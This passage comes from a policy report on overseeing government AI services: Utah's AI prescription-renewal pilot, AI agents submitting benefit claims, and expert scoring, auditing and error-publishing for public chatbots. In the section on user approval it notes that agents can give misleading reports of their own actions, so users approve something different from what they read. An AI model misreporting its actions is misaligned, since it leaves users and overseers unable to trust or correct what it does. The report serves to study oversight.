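The bound applies only to the system that the doctors tested. Adam Oskowitz, Pavelle's co-chief executive, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found some of its referrals too cautious. That could help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But suppose the new version approves the 87 requests in every 1,000 that were referred too cautiously, along with some of the 193 that were referred for good reason. The doctors would never have reviewed approvals of that kind, so the more cautious version's clean record would be weak evidence that they were sound. Replacing the underlying language model could change the system's behaviour in less predictable ways.

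A change in users can have the same effect even if the software stays the same. The first patients may be comfortable with technology and know their medicines well. If the service later attracts people with no regular doctor, one of the groups it is meant to help, more users may be unable to say what a drug is for. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among users. A deployer could address both problems by starting a new review period whenever it changes the model, adds a type of drug or begins serving a different group.

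### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and argued that patients who keep refilling a prescription without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

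The state refused, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was already operating "at the standard of care". That was a fair answer about patients in April, but it did not defend the later phases that the board feared, in which the AI would issue renewals before a doctor reviewed them.

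The state made a better argument in its May memorandum by comparing the AI with how renewals happen now. Doctors who cover for a colleague often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at each patient. Pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a man who runs out of blood pressure tablets while he waits weeks for an appointment is also at risk. The office admitted that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine him. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video consultation, but let them decline both.

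Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes other critics' concerns about drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and about whether the system needs federal review as a medical device. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original version received.

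Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that Utah has since approved. In one, an app from Nolla Health can issue a patient's first acne prescription, limited to eight creams and gels. A doctor checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Even if the doctor finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, but that may be acceptable when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Nolla also met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

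### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. It is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not decided, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance. But the office found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so most patients would be limited to $200. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals in the pilot.

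The agreement also lets a doctor be the named prescriber without dealing with the patient, and the state promises not to discipline the doctor for this. So in the later phases, a doctor's name on a prescription won't mean that a doctor looked at the case before the patient got the drug.

### When the user's approval is the only check

Doctronic's AI is designed to take an action, sending a prescription to a pharmacy. Official information services may also start to act for users, since the US government plans to let people enrol in Medicare through America.gov next year. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, could fill in a form, attach documents and submit it. The user would probably have to click a button to approve this. If no official checks the form before the agent submits it, the user's click is the only oversight of that case.

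Suppose the carer whose pension contributions bring her under the earnings limit asks an agent to claim her benefit. It enters her full pay, leaves out the contributions and shows her a summary with a "Submit" button. She would probably notice a wrong address or a missing child, but she is much less likely to notice the missing contributions because she doesn't know they matter. If she had filled in the form herself, a question about pension contributions might have alerted her to the rule.

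The official who receives the form may not help either. He can check her pay against tax records and correctly reject the claim on the figures in front of him.

There is some evidence that people approve agents' actions without much thought. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper cites research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Agents can also give misleading reports of their own actions, so a user might read a summary carefully and still approve something different from what it describes.

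*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers who approve actions all day. A citizen who approves one benefit claim a year will probably not suffer from fatigue, but unlike the programmers, she may not know enough to recognise an error.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend some remedies that suit an employer, such as training overseers and rotating them before they tire. Others, such as slowing the user down at important steps, could work in a public service. An agent should also ask for approval only at steps that are costly or hard to undo.

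The agent could ask the carer what she pays into a pension before it fills in the form, instead of only asking her to confirm the completed form is correct. Officials could review the first few hundred forms before the agent submits them, as the doctors in Utah do with renewals, and look particularly for questions the agent should have asked.

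## Oversight of the whole service by agencies, auditors and the people it serves

By reviewing the first few hundred cases, a deployer learns how its system behaved at launch. After that, benefit rules change, departments edit their web pages, and people ask questions that nobody tested. Someone has to keep checking the service for as long as it runs and be able to change it or switch it off.

### The recommendations in "Rethinking the Loop"

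In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) describe what oversight of the whole service requires when governments use AI in public benefits. The report comes from two American groups. The Center for Democracy & Technology works on civil rights in technology, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub supports people fighting benefit cuts made with software. The report draws on a workshop with officials, advocates, legal and technical experts, and people who receive benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that little research exists on what oversight should look like in practice, so their advice is informed but untested.

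Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban think the most effective protection is to ask first whether AI suits the task, and not to use it if it doesn't. ACUS also tells agencies to consider this before they offer automated legal guidance. If a chatbot makes things up or can't handle questions about people's own cases, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would probably spend the money on staff instead. They add that a bad chatbot does more harm when the agency cuts staff because of it, since fewer people are left to fix the problems it causes.

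Benefit recipients should take part from the planning stage, and an oversight body they can join should have formal powers. If the body can't approve or refuse a system, it should at least be able to demand information from the agency and its contractors. The usual 30 days for public comment may be too short for a system that took years to build. Agencies should also pay participants, without counting the payment as income when assessing their benefits.

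Overseers inside the agency need training, time and access to both the original data and the system's interpretation of it. They also need the power to modify, suspend or end the system's use, and a way to return quickly to a process run by people. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to be "extremely cautious" about adopting AI if they can't staff this oversight in the long term. The original budget should include the cost of oversight, which will reduce the savings that made the system attractive.

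They also distinguish between correcting individual decisions and correcting the system. Suppose software regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could raise the hours for each person, but it would be better for someone senior to change the software.

### Applying this advice to a chatbot

Most of these recommendations were written for systems that help officials decide claims, where each claim has a file and somebody can overturn the result. If caseworkers suddenly stop overruling the software, for example, managers should find out why. A public chatbot has no caseworkers to overrule it, so the nearest substitute is what users do next, such as asking again or ringing the helpline, though someone who believes a wrong answer won't do either.

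Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that an agency consider presuming in the claimant's favour when it can't review decisions in time. This recommendation needs more adaptation for a chatbot, which can't award a benefit but can avoid telling people that they don't qualify. The carer whose pension contributions bring her under the earnings limit would be much better off being told "You may still qualify, so apply and let an official work it out" than being told a confident "no". More people would make hopeless claims, which would take up officials' time, but that is a smaller loss than a year of missed benefit.

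The advice to involve recipients applies well here, especially the suggestion that agencies watch people use chatbots. A researcher sitting beside the carer could check her payslip afterwards and see that the pension never came up. Someone reading only the transcript would find a polite exchange about earnings with nothing obviously wrong.

Recipients can't be the only outsiders, though, because most don't know which of their circumstances matter under the rules. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would also include legal aid lawyers and community groups, who can spot trends. For example, an adviser who meets five carers in a month with the same wrong belief about pensions can see a pattern that each carer alone could not.

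### Green's burden of proof

Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it must publish a written justification, which a democratically accountable body or the public must approve.

The justification covers whether an algorithm should have a role at all. Green would ban some uses and judge the rest by how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on rigorous, open testing and the stakes. A question about an earnings limit needs little discretion, so Green would accept a trustworthy system answering it under human supervision. Deciding how much care a disabled person needs takes far more judgement, so people should make most or all of that decision even if the algorithm is good.

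If the agency relies on people to catch errors, it must also show by experiment that they can. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then testing the officials who will use the tool. For a public chatbot, the first experiment is the important one, because the public is expected to catch the errors. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how well people catch errors after launch, since behaviour changes with use.

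Until an agency has such evidence, Green would assume that the human check probably doesn't work. In the earlier illustration, users' checking reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. Without evidence of that reduction, the agency would have to justify the service at a 10% error rate. The team behind GOV.UK Chat has published no such evidence.

Green's model for public approval is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report on a surveillance technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before deciding whether to allow the technology. If New York had had a similar rule for chatbots, a councillor could have asked in 2023 how often MyCity gave correct answers about employment law.

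One can reasonably object to making every AI project go through this. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues criticise rules that require the same safeguards, such as public consultation and human review, whenever an agency uses AI. They point out that the US Supreme Court fits legal procedure to the level of risk, because government would otherwise come to a halt. Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses, so the disagreement is partly about where to set the threshold. A single threshold is hard to apply to a chatbot that covers both passport photos and disability benefits. An agency could seek approval by topic, launching with passport photos and adding disability benefits once it has evidence that the chatbot's answers on benefits are good enough.

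### Scoring live answers

The agency needs people who know the rules to read answers that real users received, because approval before launch can't show whether the answers are still right a year later. Canada's AI Answers service comes close to a working example. According to FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, experts from 15 departments scored at least 30% of the answers in four public trials.

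The scoring revealed problems in the government's own pages as well as in the software. Canada.ca reports that the employment department found outdated instructions for submitting forms, and another department found gaps and passages that weren't in plain language. Reviewers also complained that links led to general topic pages instead of the page the user needed. Some users hadn't scrolled far enough to see the chatbot's clarifying questions, so the team added an indicator that there was more to read.

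An expert should score accuracy and appropriateness separately, so that an answer that states the earnings limit correctly still loses marks for appropriateness if the chatbot never raised pension contributions. If the expert marks an answer as wrong or unsuitable, someone has to find the cause, because the fix depends on it.

| Cause of the carer's wrong answer | How the agency can tell | Repair |
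|---|---|---|
| The official page leaves out pension contributions | The page has the same gap | Edit the page |
| The search missed the right passage | The rule is on the site but not in the text the model received | Change how the search divides or ranks pages |
| The model ignored the rule | The rule is in the text it received | Change the instructions or the model |
| The carer didn't mention her pension | The answer would suit someone without one | Make the chatbot ask |

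After the repair, the team should ask the question again in several wordings, more than once each, because the answers can vary. It should also rerun questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly, in case the repair has broken something else. Then the team should sample live answers on the subject again.

Software can do some of the scoring. In the third Canadian trial, 174 of the 1,155 evaluations were automatic and covered similar answers to similar questions. Automatic scoring saves experts from marking the same answer repeatedly, but if a rule changes and nobody updates the approved answer, the software may keep passing a reply that is now wrong.

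### How many answers the experts must score

Suppose an agency wants to know whether its chatbot gets 5% or 10% of answers wrong. Experts score 100 random answers, and the agency decides in advance to conclude that the error rate is 10% if they find eight or more errors, and 5% if they find fewer. The agency would reach the wrong conclusion about 13% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 21% of the time if it were 10%.

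An agency or auditor that checks 300 answers would expect 15 errors if the true error rate is 5% and 30 if it is 10%. If it takes 22 or more errors as a sign of the higher rate, it has about a one in twenty chance of being wrong, whichever of the two rates is true.

Checking whether a repair has halved the error rate takes more answers, because chance affects both the sample taken before the repair and the one taken after it. Let p₁ be the error rate before and p₂ the rate after. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each sample is roughly:

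n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 431. The two samples together contain 862 answers. At ten minutes per answer, one expert would need about four weeks to score them, which is feasible for a national service.

In the Canadian trials, the reported error rate fell from 5% in the second trial, where experts scored 994 answers, to 3.3% in the third. Even with samples that large, the fall is borderline statistically significant. The third trial also recruited users from different pages, so its questions may have been easier.

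A random sample contains few answers on rare subjects, even serious ones. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 1,000 are about entitlement to benefits, a random sample of 800 would include only about 80 benefits answers. If 20% of those were wrong, the estimated error rate for benefits answers would have a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points either way. Scoring 400 benefits answers and 400 others instead would reduce that margin to about four points.

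The agency then has to correct for the extra benefits answers when it reports an overall error rate. If experts find 80 errors among the 400 benefits answers and 20 among the 400 others, 12.5% of the sample is wrong. But benefits make up only a tenth of the traffic, so the service's error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%, or 6.5%. The agency should also publish the 20% rate for benefits answers, because the overall rate doesn't show that they are wrong more often.

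### Whether experts can agree on a right answer

All this assumes that experts can tell whether an answer is right. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint mainly about policing, doubt that anyone can measure the accuracy of general-purpose AI in this way. Facial recognition either matches the right person or it doesn't, but a written answer can mislead by what it omits or emphasises even if every statement in it is true. How much that matters depends on the reader.

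This objection is stronger for scoring intelligence summaries than for scoring answers about filing deadlines, which an expert can check against the law. Benefits answers fall in between. Two advisers may agree on the earnings limit but disagree about whether the chatbot should have mentioned pensions to someone who asked only for the figure. The agency can measure such disagreement by giving the same 100 answers to two experts who don't see each other's scores. If they disagree about 15 of them, a reported fall in errors from 10% to 5% could come from a change of scorers.

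Asking a sample of users what they did afterwards would help to assess appropriateness. The Government of Canada (2026) advises departments to judge an AI help tool by the accuracy of its answers and by how many people report that it solved their problem, rather than by how many people use it. But the carer might report that her problem was solved because she now wrongly believed that she couldn't claim. An adviser would learn more by going through a few dozen users' circumstances with their consent.

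### Publishing the errors

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to publish how well a system works overall and for different groups of people, its known errors and any changes made to it. Agencies should regularly use these reports to decide whether to keep using the system. The AI Answers team has done part of this by publishing error rates, complaints about links and the finding that follow-up questions were slightly more likely to get wrong answers.

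Users can't learn from error rates whether they were affected, but they could from a public error log with specific entries, such as "Between 3 March and 19 May, some answers about the earnings limit left out pension contributions. If we told you that you earned too much, check again." Advisers and journalists could search the log, and other agencies could test their own chatbots for the same mistake. A log of changes would also have shown users that America.gov's answer about the 2020 election had changed overnight.

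Staying silent carries risks, though officials may fear that openness will make their service look worse than one that publishes nothing. After the Canadian audit, the news outlet Ricochet reported that the tax chatbot's information was incorrect or incomplete "most of the time". If the tax agency had published a sample of graded answers, it could have replied with better evidence, provided that people trusted the graders.

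### Auditors and ombudsmen

The Canadian audit was independent, but its test of the chatbot was brief and came late. In Britain, audits of public-sector algorithms are sporadic and often lack rigorous public reporting or a way for people to seek redress, according to the literature review in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026). Relins and Birks call for a national body that can gather evidence independently and has the authority to decide when AI is ready for use.

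The FWD50 talk argues instead that expert scoring should be part of the system's design and that later audits can't replace it. The departments' experts probably find more than an annual visit would. But they are marking answers based on their own departments' pages, for a government that wants the service to succeed. Although they have already reported faults in those pages, someone outside should check their marking.

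That check can use a small sample. Suppose the agency reports that 5% of answers are wrong, and an auditor regrades 100 of the answers that its experts passed. If six of those are wrong, the real error rate is about 5% + 0.95 × 6%, or 10.7%. With only 100 answers regraded, the real rate could be from about 7% to 17%, but even 7% would show that the agency had understated its errors. The auditor must choose the answers itself from the complete logs, because an agency could otherwise hand over its best ones.

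An ombudsman usually investigates after receiving a complaint. If a carer complained and provided a saved transcript, the ombudsman could request every answer the service gave about earnings limits that month, which the carer could never obtain herself. But people who don't know they were misled don't complain, so an ombudsman also needs the power to investigate without a complaint.

### Telling people that an earlier answer was wrong

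Correcting the chatbot does not help someone who has already acted on its wrong answer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend using letters, application portals and call-centre staff to tell people that an error may have affected them. Telling them is fairly simple when an agency has wrongly assessed a claim and knows the claimant's address.

Chatbot users are often anonymous. Neither GOV.UK Chat's transparency record nor Canada.ca's account of the AI Answers trials describes a procedure for telling past users that an answer was wrong. AI Answers shows a chat ID below each answer, which could make this possible. Months later, a user could enter the ID on a web page to see whether experts had corrected the answer. An app could check automatically, without the government needing to identify the user, by downloading a list of corrected chats and comparing it with those saved on the phone.

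Because experts read only a sample, the notice should go to everyone who asked about the subject. If 2,000 people asked about the earnings limit and 200 got the wrong answer, the other 1,800 would get a message they didn't need. But reading "If you pay into a pension, check your answer again" takes a few seconds, while a missed claim could cost hundreds or thousands of pounds. People would learn to ignore these messages if they got too many, so the agency should send them only for errors that affect money, health or legal rights.

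The notice also has to arrive in time. A correction in May is too late for a landlord to meet a January deadline, though it might help him ask for relief from the penalty. If agencies had to compensate people for wrong answers, they might hesitate to send notices that could lead to claims. A law requiring them to send the notice could reduce this problem.

### Mistakes that reach people before anyone looks

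Monitoring cannot prevent the first wrong answer. If experts score a random 3% of answers, a repeated mistake will reach about 33 people on average before it appears in the sample, and more while someone finds the cause and repairs it. Scoring a third of all answers would reduce that average to three people. This was practical in trials with about 3,000 questions, but the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot received more than 657,000 questions in one filing season, so experts would have had to score about 219,000 answers. A sample of about 430 answers is enough to estimate the error rate of a service of any size, but how quickly experts find a particular mistake depends on the share of answers they read.

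Agencies can find some mistakes sooner by asking the chatbot their own questions every day, especially after a rule changes. The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark has thousands of questions they could start from, though they would have to update the expected answers and add questions in which the user leaves out a fact that changes the answer.

An agency may also have reasons not to look for errors. The minister who launched the chatbot has praised it, the savings depend on fewer phone calls, and any error the experts find could make headlines. The monitoring can fail without anyone falsifying results if the agency samples the easy topics, gives the experts two minutes for each answer, or puts off the next round of checks until after the budget.

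Naming a responsible official makes it harder for a service to leave accuracy to its users. In CSPS's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a video from Canada's school for public servants, product manager Gil Côté explains that government policy makes departments' heads of communications accountable for accuracy. The service still tells users always to check the answers, but an official also has to explain the wrong ones.

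The agency can also commit in advance to stop the chatbot from answering certain questions if it makes too many errors. It could announce that outside experts will score 300 of the chatbot's answers about benefits entitlement every three months. If they found 22 or more errors, the chatbot would send entitlement questions to advisers until a new sample passed. People would lose some correct answers in the meantime, so the agency would need enough advisers to take the calls.
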